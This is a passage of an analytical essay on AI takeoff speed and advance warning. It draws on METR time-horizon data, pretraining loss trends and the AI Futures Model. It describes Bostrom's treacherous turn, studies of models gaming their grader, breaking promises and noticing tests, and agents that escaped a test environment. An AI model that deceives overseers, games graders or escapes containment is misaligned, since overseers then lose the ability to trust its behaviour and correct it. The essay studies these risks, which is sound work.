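There was not much of a jump anyway, since the silver medal came a year before the gold. Christiano had guessed 20% for a silver or bronze. Judging by the figures they gave, both men had thought a gold by 2025 unlikely. The result is evidence that AI was improving faster than either expected, but weaker evidence about whether the improvement was gradual.

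### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates them by the length of the tasks they can complete. It has people do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, records how long they take, and then gives the same tasks to the models. If a task takes people a time $t$, METR estimates a model's chance of success as roughly

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

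where $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The chance is one half when $t = h$, and METR calls $h$ the model's time horizon.

METR first estimated that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. In January 2026 it revised its task set and found a much faster pace among recent models. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the revision, gives a doubling time of about three and a half months, or tenfold growth a year. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in February that METR's data did not support exponential growth, but later results have not looked like a slowdown.

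In mid-January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The leading model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. Its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months after that model and had a horizon of about twelve hours. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative.

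Going from five hours to twelve takes 1.26 doublings, or about nine months at the old rate of one doubling every seven months. By AI Impacts' method, Opus 4.6 was therefore about six months ahead of that trend. The 95% confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model might have been slightly behind the trend or about two years ahead of it.

The smallest jumps that AI Impacts recorded were equal to ten years of progress at the previous rate. On the old trend, a jump of that size would have taken AI from five-hour tasks to tasks that take more than three centuries of full-time work, so the absence of one is not very reassuring.

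*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), published in November by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, gives the newest version of the trend. It adds tasks that would take people far longer, and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse at work that needs judgment than at coding. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

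One explanation is that developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for correct answers. This works well when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and less well when nobody knows for months whether a research direction was good. The time horizon may therefore be rising fastest on the tasks that are easiest to put in a test.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared straight, bent and curved trend lines on four measures of AI ability. On three of them, it found that progress accelerated in about 2024, around when developers introduced "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. The fourth, a set of unusual programming tasks, fitted a single straight line. Epoch AI suggested that recent training had not prepared models for the conditions of that test, which allows only five tries at each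 task and no outside tools.

### The break in pretraining

Developers build a language model in two main stages, pretraining and then reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word or fragment of a word (a "token") in an enormous amount of text. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed that laboratories set shared safety limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

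Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate it. For each token in a text the model has not seen, take the probability $p_i$ that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i.$$

A model that always gives the right token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. At a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22.

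In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the results for 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability a model gave to the right token rose by about 2% a year in relative terms during the first period and about 17% a year during the second.

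Nine months of progress at the new rate equals more than five years at the old one, so by AI Impacts' count OpenAI was between four and five years ahead of its old trend by mid-November. This is the largest departure from trend in any of these measurements. METR drew two straight lines that meet at February 2026, but there are so few models after that date that it is hard to tell whether progress became steadily faster or made one or two large jumps.

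The old trend in loss was unusually flat. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. GPT-5.2 is clearly more capable, but OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from the later stage of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability.

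In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw offers a fairly mundane explanation for the break. OpenAI, gw recalls, had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president then described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's view, if the company fixed its problems and applied a backlog of ordinary human ideas, loss would fall quickly for a while and then slow down again. Toby Ord has also worried that the shape of the graph is an artifact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that its sample of code is small.

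The broader measures lend some support to these doubts. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR note from December 5 on why the loss data break their trend when two indices of capability do not. METR suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output, so a model that predicts text better doesn't necessarily gain more from a long chain of thought.

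For now, the break looks like a real change of slope in one part of AI progress at one company. Anthropic published its own loss curve on December 4. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, cautioned in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. A laboratory under a limit on loss could put its effort into reinforcement learning instead.

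### Smooth trends that look like jumps

The number of famous mathematical problems AI solves could jump suddenly even if its mathematical ability grew smoothly. Famous problems stay open because they are too hard for the best mathematicians, and after decades of failed attempts, many of these are only slightly too hard. An AI that improves steadily will solve none of them for years. Once it surpasses the best mathematicians, it can solve many of them within a few months.

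Scott Alexander illustrated this effect in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* with an AI whose IQ triples every year. An increase from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while a later increase from 66 to 200, at the same rate of improvement, changes everything in society.

AI's progress from silver to gold at the mathematical olympiad gave people some notice that research mathematics might be next. But nobody could work out from the medals or a graph of loss which problems AI would solve or when. Yudkowsky said of OpenAI's chart that no one on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Christiano could therefore be right that the underlying progress is gradual, and people could still be surprised by what AI can suddenly do.

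### AI that speeds up AI research

Christiano expected AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is great at it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) gives evidence that the mediocre stage has arrived. METR judged that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

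Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. A model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the quality of the algorithms. Suppose these used to contribute growth at rates $c$ and $s$. If computing power keeps growing as before and total growth doubles, the contribution from algorithms has to rise to $s'$, where

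$$c + s' = 2(c + s), \qquad \frac{s'}{s} = 2 + \frac{c}{s}.$$

Algorithms must therefore improve three times as fast if they and computing power contributed equally, and 2.5 times as fast if algorithms contributed twice as much.

Researchers also need computing power to run experiments. If labor and experiments matter equally, progress grows with the square root of each, so tripling progress through labor alone takes nine times as much labor. Cotra allows for uncertainty and gets a range of four to nine times as much. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and Cotra's final guess is about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelve.

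Opinion on how much AI was speeding up AI research had shifted quickly. Earlier in 2026, Benjamin Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress a great deal. In July, Kwa, a METR researcher, argued that AI had more than doubled the individual productivity of Anthropic's staff, based on how much code they were producing. One reader replied that faster coding had let their own team test more product ideas, but that they found good ones about as often as before.

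The blogger nostalgebraist has raised the most serious challenge to METR's reading. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and no one attributed that to AI assistance. Anthropic's rate doubled a year later. If AI assistance had added a second doubling to the one from reasoning, the leading models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, but each company seems to have had only one doubling. Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

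Outsiders can't settle this while METR's reasons are redacted. The published data don't even show clearly whether Anthropic's progress steepened or jumped. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a reader replotted METR's graph and found that it also fits a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. Later progress should help settle it, because a one-time gain from a new training method will not repeat, while a feedback loop should make progress steepen again.

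### From Davidson's model to its successors

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, which estimated about three years between partial and full automation of cognitive work, is now mostly of historical interest. Forecasters have moved on to the AI Futures Model, which focuses on when AI will automate AI research and how quickly AI will improve after that. In February, METR (2026) used a simplified version with eight parameters, which projected that 99% of AI research would be automated in about 2032.

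Nine months later, Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation from METR's report on Anthropic implied superintelligence within a year. Christiano's 2021 example, in which the speed of AI research doubles ever more quickly, suggests a similar timeline. If METR's twofold figure marks the first doubling, all the remaining ones fit into twelve months. But the example assumes that each doubling takes half as long as the last, and only one has happened so far.

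Davidson examines that assumption in *Updates from METR report* (2026). The feedback loop has three links: more capable AI does more research labor, more labor adds to total research effort, and more effort yields more capable AI. Davidson thinks METR's report makes the first link look much stronger than expected. Davidson also takes it to rule out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop labor from helping much, since progress has already doubled without being held back by such a shortage. A shortage could still limit progress later, and some new algorithms may show their value only in larger training runs. Davidson became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow.

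### World output and Christiano's test

None of this is visible yet in world output, the measure Christiano chose. Output still grows by about 3% a year, and even the eight-year doubling he expected early in the sequence would require 9%.

His test, a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling, has not failed, because output hasn't doubled in a single year either. But a short timeline makes it hard to pass. Suppose the first one-year doubling begins $T$ years from now, with $T$ less than four. The four years before it then include $4 - T$ years of ordinary growth that have already happened, and the yearly growth factor $g$ over the remaining time has to satisfy

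$$1.03^{\,4-T}\, g^{T} = 2.$$

If three years remain, output must grow by 25% a year. If two remain, it must grow by 37% a year, and if only one remains, by 83%. Output could miss these targets even if AI ability rises smoothly, because companies need time to adopt new systems, build factories and get the necessary permission. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, and software alone cannot produce most of it.

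So the test partly measures how much time the economy has to respond. When Christiano proposed it in 2018, many people thought AGI was decades away, and AI that became useful several years before AGI would have had time to affect the growth figures. If AIs take over within 6 to 12 months, as he has more recently warned they might, his prediction about output will very probably fail, unless the first one-year doubling comes several years after the takeover. That failure would not show that AI capabilities had jumped, because METR's measurements would still show a climb that began years earlier and got steeper.

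## Whether weaker systems reveal the dangers of stronger ones

METR's measurements show how quickly AI is becoming more capable, but they don't show whether a more capable AI will do what its developers want. To learn that in advance, researchers have to study existing systems and hope that later ones will go wrong in similar ways. Hanson relied on this similarity when he expected concrete signs of trouble before it was too late. A gradual takeoff gives researchers more intermediate systems to study, but those systems may not have the same faults as their successors, or may have them without any visible sign.

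### Bostrom's treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined developers who confine a new AI and plan to release it once it has behaved well for long enough. Unknown to them, the AI has a goal they would reject. While it is weak, it may pursue this goal clumsily, and the developers correct it. As it becomes more capable, it works out that they will change it or shut it down if they discover this goal, and give it more freedom if it cooperates. It therefore cooperates to further its goal, and its behavior improves as it gets smarter. Once people can no longer stop it, it has no reason to cooperate and acts against them without warning. Bostrom called this last step the treacherous turn.

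Good behavior in tests would then tell developers very little. Suppose they think an AI has a probability $p$ of being dangerous. A safe AI passes every test, and a dangerous one passes each test with probability $q$. After $n$ passes, the probability that the AI is dangerous is

$$\frac{p\,q^n}{p\,q^n + (1-p)}.$$

If an AI has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous AI passes each safety test half the time while a safe one always passes, five passes lower the probability that it is dangerous to about 0.35%. But if a dangerous AI recognizes tests and passes them all, the probability is still 10% after a thousand passes.

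Bostrom also thought that early accidents might lead people to conclude, wrongly, that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is. In his story, driverless trucks sometimes crash and a military drone kills civilians. Investigators blame errors of judgment by the software, so engineers make it smarter, and accidents become rarer. By then the critics who predicted disaster have been wrong many times, and many careers depend on development continuing.

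The conclusion is correct for those accidents, because incompetence caused them, but wrong for an AI with a bad goal, which becomes more dangerous as it becomes more competent.

A treacherous turn can happen without deception. Bostrom gave the example of an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While the AI is weak, it can do this only by being useful. Once it is much stronger, it may find that putting electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain works better. The AI might not have had this plan while its developers were testing it, in which case even a perfect lie detector would not have revealed the danger.

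None of this requires a sudden takeoff. The AI could take years to go from clumsy misbehavior to skilled cooperation, though a longer transition would give people more chances to catch it.

### Shah's case for fixing problems as they appear

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), Shah agreed that an AI that caused human extinction would almost certainly have deceived people first, since otherwise they would have turned it off. But he would be very surprised if nobody had caught an AI deceiving people in an earlier, less serious case. He couldn't really imagine what would convince him that AIs would make a treacherous turn without having tried to deceive anyone before.

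Shah also expected researchers to fix the underlying problem rather than patch the symptom and carry on. His example was fairness, which drew a great deal of research once someone noticed that AI systems treated some groups of people unfairly. Companies kept using the systems in the meantime, which he thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. Developers would have a much stronger reason to be careful with a risk of extinction, since they would die too.

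A more tentative reason for his optimism was that AIs might become easier to understand as they improved. He thought they would learn concepts that people use, because those concepts are useful for almost any task. Researchers might then find a part of a neural network that responds when one person in a conversation is trying to deceive another.

Before taking other researchers' opinions into account, Shah estimated a roughly 90% chance that AI would not cause extinction by working against people. The estimate assumed that the AI safety field vanished but its existing work and conscientious AI researchers remained. He called the figure extremely rough and said that 90% felt overconfident.

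Bergal (2019), in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, attributed his view largely to his belief that progress would be gradual and that researchers would correct problems. The interview shows how much depended on the first of these. If AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, Shah put the chance of doom at 70% or perhaps more, though he held this figure less firmly. If $s$ is the probability of a takeoff that sudden, the two estimates are consistent only if

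$$0.7\,s \le 0.1, \qquad s \le \tfrac{1}{7} \approx 14\%.$$

Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. Someone who used that figure but otherwise shared Shah's views would have to put the risk at 23% or more, assuming Christiano and Shah meant roughly the same thing by a fast takeoff.

Asya Bergal, one of Shah's interviewers, objected that researchers might mistake a deception for an ordinary error and then release a bigger system that was better at deceiving them. Shah thought it would be strange if nobody investigated the error, but he admitted that he had no particular argument against her objection. Bergal also suggested that competition might push developers to continue despite failures. Shah was inclined to doubt this, because he thought even a country that expected the winner to take everything would rather lose than go extinct.

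Readers of Shah's interview questioned whether researchers actually fix problems. One pointed to image generators that left out whole categories of picture, and said their designers had mostly patched around this fault because the pictures looked so good. Shah replied that researchers do patch around faults when little is at stake. Another reader said that testing designs by trial and error stops working once the AI is clever enough to notice the test and behave as the testers want.

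This last objection seems the most serious, because Shah's argument requires AIs to attempt deceptions that fail. Suppose five successive systems each try to deceive their developers once. If developers catch 30% of attempts, the chance that they catch none of the five is $0.7^5$, or about 17%. If the AIs try only when the chance of getting caught is 2%, that figure rises to about 90%. Shah's argument therefore holds for AIs that are impulsive or overconfident, and a gradual takeoff makes it more likely that such AIs will exist for a while. The OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environment in July 2026 acted long before they were strong enough to escape the consequences, which somewhat supports his view.

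### Christiano's slower failure

Shah's 90% estimate did not cover one kind of disaster, which would not require any AI to deceive people. He told AI Impacts that people might gradually hand power to AIs that did everything better, until the AIs ran the whole economy and people had little say in it.

Christiano had described something similar in "What failure looks like" in March 2019. AI may become much better at pursuing goals that people can measure than goals they can't. A police force can use it to reduce reported crime, which is easier than reducing crime, and a company can use it to make customers say they are satisfied. At first, when a measure stops matching what people care about, they notice and change the measure. But AI then gets better at meeting the new measure, and eventually people need AI to understand what is going wrong. Meanwhile many people are getting richer, and thoughtful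 people disagree about whether things are going well. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that society has lost control.

The essay also describes a more abrupt failure. Training might produce AIs that seek influence, since performing well in training would help them gain it. Developers would remove the obvious cases, and the rest would behave well for as long as that served them. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might disrupt so many automated systems at once that people could not recover.

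Christiano thought people might well understand this risk in general terms beforehand. But they would struggle to say how large it was, and reducing it could be expensive, so they might wait for a clear warning shot. He warned that if they were good at fixing small failures quickly, they might never see a medium-sized failure that could serve as that warning.

This is a problem for Shah's argument, because the quick repairs he was counting on could remove the evidence that would justify stronger measures. The problem arises only if the repairs are superficial, since a developer who has fixed the underlying cause doesn't need another warning. Yudkowsky would not have expected people to respond well even to clear warning signs.

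### Models that learn to please their grader

In 2019 researchers had no AI capable enough to test most of these arguments, but they have since run some relevant experiments. A model trained by reinforcement learning may learn to do whatever its automatic grader rewards instead of what its developers intend. As long as the grader rewards the intended behavior, this model behaves identically to one that has learned to do what its developers intend.

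In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow the grader or users by changing what the models believed each preferred. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one programming style and users preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then wrote code in the style it believed the grader preferred, the model was following the grader and not the users.

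The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it usually identified that party. They then applied it to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Later checkpoints favored the grader more when its preferences conflicted with those of users or OpenAI's leaders, or with European law. The model's choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so it had not simply become more responsive to any authority described to it.

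Another experiment tested honesty by requiring the model to promise a supervisor that it would not use an editing tool it needed to complete its task. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded completing tasks and leaders who wanted honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders wanted tasks completed.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded honesty | Ratio of the odds |
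|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

During training, the model's honesty came to depend much more on what it thought would earn a reward. A developer who tested only models that believed the grader rewarded honesty would have seen promise-breaking fall from 24% to 9% and concluded that training was making the model more honest. This resembles Bostrom's warning that behavior under test might improve while the underlying problem gets worse.

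This is still far from a treacherous turn. A model that seeks reward for its own sake has no long-term plan to take over, and the experiment does not distinguish it from one that uses reward as a means to something else. The o3 checkpoints also wrote openly about their graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts from tests designed to bring out this behavior. So researchers found a potentially serious fault in a fairly weak model and published it, much as Shah expected.

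Models do not always put such reasoning into words. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader it never mentioned. OpenAI has also written that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

The evidence that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Olmo may not have learned to seek reward, or the invented documents may not have changed its beliefs enough. The original team had needed many revisions to get reliable results and had warned that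 a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret. Nobody yet knows how common the problem is.

If models commonly guess what their graders want, this will be hard to train away, because a model that guesses correctly gets a high score and training has nothing to penalize. When developers catch a model misbehaving and train against that, they may only teach it that the grader objects to that behavior in that setting.

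### How unwanted traits spread

If researchers knew why training makes some traits more common, they might be able to anticipate a fault before it became widespread. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026), Van der Weij and colleagues proposed Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures responsible, and tested it on several models and training pipelines.

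*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) takes a related approach, using an equation that George Price introduced to describe how natural selection changes the frequency of genes. For a trait that each answer either has or lacks, the part of the equation that describes selection becomes

$$\Delta z = \frac{z(1-z)(w_1 - w_0)}{\bar{w}},$$

where $z$ is the share of answers with the trait, $w_1$ and $w_0$ are the average rewards with and without it, and $\bar{w}$ is the average over all answers. Nobody has to reward the trait deliberately. It spreads if answers that have it tend to score better for any reason.

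Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 1% of its answers, and those answers succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 50% of the time. One idealized round of training raises the share to only 1.2%, but each round multiplies the odds by 1.2, so the share reaches about 6% after ten rounds and about half after 25. Someone who read 100 answers at the start would have more than a one-in-three chance of seeing no examples of this. An early system can therefore look nearly free of a fault that later becomes common, even without any concealment.

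The post *Physics of RL* proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A trick that works on only one of a hundred kinds of task gets about a hundredth of the practice, whereas working out what the grader rewards can help with all of them. In its toy model, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate even if it was very unlikely at the start.

Developers who want more general AI have good reason to make training more varied. If more varied training favors reward-seeking in real systems, as predicted, researchers who study weaker models will tend to underestimate how much their successors seek reward. But researchers who can measure this pressure while reward-seeking is still rare could predict the increase, much as Fermi calculated in advance where his pile would reach the threshold for a self-sustaining chain reaction.

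### Fixing the failures people know about

AI can now help with the repairs that Shah expected researchers to make. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten known problems in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (going along with a user's false belief) and privacy violations. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the existing research, proposed ways to retrain the small model, and tried them for up to two days. The agents were not allowed to copy a stronger model's answers.

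The agents tried to improve several tests at once. Their score on each was the share of the remaining gap they closed,

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}},$$

so a model that went from 60% to 80% closed half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any one test shows no improvement.

For all ten problems, the best method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and mostly held up in longer conversations designed to provoke bad behavior. When agents worked on only one test, the improvement did not generalize. This suggests that a developer who relies on a single test to correct a fault may not have corrected much of it.

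The agents also did better than people on the seven problems for which 28 experienced researchers had suggested solutions. On average, the agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours. The comparison was uneven because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts.

These methods reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap. Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. A weaker AI can therefore help correct known faults in a stronger one, and a gradual takeoff would give people many chances to use weaker AIs this way.

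But a model that had learned to please graders would also do well on these tests, including the unseen ones. The unseen tests show that the agents did more than teach the answers to particular questions, but not how the model would behave if it believed nobody was checking. The researchers also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further reinforcement learning, which might bring the faults back.

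Success with ten known problems is also weak evidence about unknown ones, because researchers chose the ten partly for being easy to measure. Chen and colleagues point out that some faults may be too minor in today's models for anyone to have built a test for them, yet become dangerous in later models. Other faults may appear only when an AI works alone for days. Each attempt to fix those would take much longer than the half-hour training runs in this study, so safety could improve more slowly than capability.

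*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a worse possibility, in which automated research produces a convincing argument that the next AI is safe, but neither people nor AIs notice a serious mistake in it. This could happen without any AI sabotaging the work. Developers would then release a dangerous system with more confidence than if they had done no research.

Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict new faults in each generation of AI from what researchers knew about the previous one. This would also test Shah's expectation directly by showing how often a fault had been visible one generation earlier. But the record would include only faults that somebody eventually found.

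## Whether takeoff views explain who expected warning

Much of Shah's optimism depended on a gradual takeoff, and people often assume that takeoff speed explains the whole debate about warning. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the usual argument that a slow takeoff would let people see the change coming and test AIs slightly below human level. In a fast takeoff, transformative AI would arrive while the conventional view was still that it was thirty years away.

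Calling takeoff speed the root of the dispute about warning could mean any of three things. It could mean that a particular kind of takeoff logically implies a particular amount of warning. It could mean that writers first formed their views on takeoff and then based their views on warning on them. Or it could mean that a writer's view of takeoff predicts their view of warning, which can be true even if neither view implies the other, since both may come from some third belief.

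### What follows from a sudden takeoff

The inference from a sudden takeoff to little warning is fairly sound. *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski 2019) traces three of Bostrom's conclusions in *Superintelligence* to the assumption of a sudden jump in AI capability. A single AI can dominate the world only if it is far ahead of every other AI. People cannot solve the problem by trial and error if there are no weaker systems to practice on. A treacherous turn is more likely to surprise people if no weaker AI has already tried one and failed. This third conclusion depends less on a jump than the other two, because an AI could also learn to hide its goals over several years.

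AI Impacts similarly wrote in 2018 that preparing for one party to gain a decisive strategic advantage, or for one all-important deployment, mattered only to the extent that a jump in AI progress was likely.

The reverse inference, from gradual progress to plenty of warning, is much weaker, partly because an AI might hide what it can do. In Scott Alexander's example, an AI's IQ doubles every six months and must rise from 200 to 800 before it can build a weapon that would destroy humanity, so it only needs to pretend to be less clever than it is for a year.

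A little arithmetic shows how much takeoff speed can matter to different people. Let $a$ be the chance that AIs which are dangerous but still stoppable exist for some time before an unstoppable one. Let $q$ be the chance that, if they do, they reveal the danger, people believe it, and the response comes in time. Then

$$P(\text{usable warning}) = a\,q.$$

If $a$ is 0.9 in a gradual takeoff and 0.1 in a sudden one, a gradual takeoff raises the chance of usable warning by $0.8\,q$. That is 64 percentage points for someone who trusts researchers and governments enough to set $q$ at 0.8, but only four for someone who sets it at 0.05. These numbers are invented, and a longer takeoff would probably also raise $q$ a little. Still, two people can agree on the logic and disagree about whether takeoff speed is important because they set $q$ differently.

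Adamczewski thought $q$ would be high in a gradual takeoff because AI would stay at each level long enough for people to see small accidents and fix the cause. Even a moderate jump, on this view, might lead to accidents that killed thousands rather than everyone. In the discussion of *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, one reader was confident only that a 200-year takeoff would be slow enough. The same reader imagined decades of worsening accidents, with some countries banning AGI research and others speeding it up in the hope that smarter systems would help. In this scenario, people have ample warning but keep arguing about it until an accident kills everyone.

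In the same discussion, Shah said that whether one AI can seize control depends on the gap between the best AI and the next best, but whether people gradually lose control to AIs in general depends on the gap between AIs and people. If progress is gradual and widely shared, the first gap may stay small while the second keeps growing.

### Eight positions compared

The table gives each writer's main position and lists Yudkowsky's 2008 and 2017 positions separately. "Silent" means the writer takes no clear position in their main texts on warning.

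| Writer | Expected takeoff | Expected warning | Stated reason | Start work early? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Sudden, inside one project | None that people can count on | Self-improvement can pass a threshold abruptly | Yes, and finish before takeoff |
| Yudkowsky, 2017 | Mostly silent, with some weight on a surprise | Signs, but none that everyone accepts | People can't tell what a success means, and they fear looking foolish | Yes |
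| Hanson | Gradual and widely shared | Concrete trouble before it is too late | Progress comes from many small advances | No, except for a few people keeping watch |
| Christiano | Probably gradual, over a few years | AI's importance becomes obvious, but a clear warning shot may never come | Worse versions come first, but quick repairs can hide deeper faults | Yes |
| Grace | Probably no large jump | No fire alarm, but concern that builds up | People persuade one another bit by bit | Silent on timing |
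| Shah | Probably gradual | People catch weaker AIs deceiving them | Some deceptions should fail before one succeeds | Worth some effort, but silent on urgency |
| Bostrom | Fast or moderate | Little, and good behavior may mislead | A weak AI has reason to hide its goals | Yes |
| Wei Dai | Silent, but accepts Hanson's assumption for argument's sake | Signs may already have passed | Safe AI may take longer to build than unsafe AI | Yes |

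Six of these rows give a view on takeoff. In all six, that view predicts whether the person expected warning, if "warning" means only that people will see something happening. Yudkowsky in 2008 and Bostrom expected little warning, while Hanson, Christiano, Grace and Shah expected visible signs of some kind.

If "warning" means usable warning, takeoff views predict much less well who expected it. The four who leaned toward gradual progress split evenly. Hanson and Shah thought people would probably see the trouble and deal with it, while Christiano feared they might "drop the ball" and Grace suspected that the moment for coordinated action would come too late.

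Takeoff views do no better at predicting who wanted to start early. Four writers have a stated view on takeoff and a clear answer about starting early. Guessing "yes" for those who expected a faster takeoff and "no" for the gradualists would be right for Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson but wrong for Christiano. Guessing "yes" for all four would also be right three times.

The table has only eight rows, and they are not a random sample. People who expect gradual progress seldom write at length about AI risk unless they have some other reason to worry, so the table probably understates how important takeoff views were among AI researchers in general.

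### How the writers reached their views

Hanson is the clearest example of someone who based his expectations about warning on his view of takeoff. He thought foom very unlikely, so he advised most people to wait. But his long timelines seem to explain more of his disagreement with Christiano than their views on the shape of progress do.

Christiano gave a 35% chance that human labor would become obsolete within twenty years. If a research field takes that long to build, then on his forecast even a field started immediately had about a one-in-three chance of being ready too late. Someone who expected obsolescence in two centuries could wait a hundred years to start and still have plenty of time. Neither calculation depends on whether progress is sudden or gradual.

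Yudkowsky reasoned from takeoff in 2008, but in 2017 he relied mainly on how people behave and on how hard it is to interpret a success. He may have already made up his mind and been looking for further support. His published arguments can't settle this, because the arguments a writer is willing to defend may not be the ones that first persuaded them.

His colleagues did not treat takeoff as a side issue. When MIRI had gone a long time without publishing a full reply to Christiano and AI Impacts, Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained in *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds* that this did not mean Yudkowsky and Soares now agreed with Christiano or thought the disagreement unimportant.

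Shah had a separate reason for expecting people to respond well. He wrote in reply to Adamczewski that this expectation came mostly from a general "faith in humanity to deal with the problem". He admitted that nobody had explained well and in detail why the problem would not arise or how people would fix it. He also doubted that early faults would be easy to fix just because they were easy to see, since an AI with such faults might still be useful enough to sell.

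A writer's views on takeoff speed and on advance warning may both come from a belief about what intelligence is, without either view being derived from the other. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* quotes a comparison by Bensinger, who imagined two people in the early twentieth century arguing about a nuclear bomb before either understood the physics, one picturing a better kind of TNT and the other a small sun. Similarly, if intelligence is one mechanism that does little until it is complete, takeoff will probably be sudden, and people will learn little about the system that works from the ones before it. If intelligence is a large collection of skills, progress will be smoother and people will learn more from earlier systems.

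Sammy Martin suggested a way to make this disagreement more concrete. Stuart Russell had listed four abilities that AI still lacked: understanding language as people do, learning cumulatively, discovering new kinds of action, and managing its own mental activity. Martin imagined an AI that was good at the first three and mediocre at the fourth. He thought Christiano would expect it to be reasonably capable compared with an AI that had all four, while MIRI would expect it to be much less capable. The chatbots of 2024 were good at language and much worse at cumulative learning, yet many people found them useful. This fits Christiano's view better, although it doesn't show what will happen when an AI gains the last missing ability.

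### Old conclusions and new arguments

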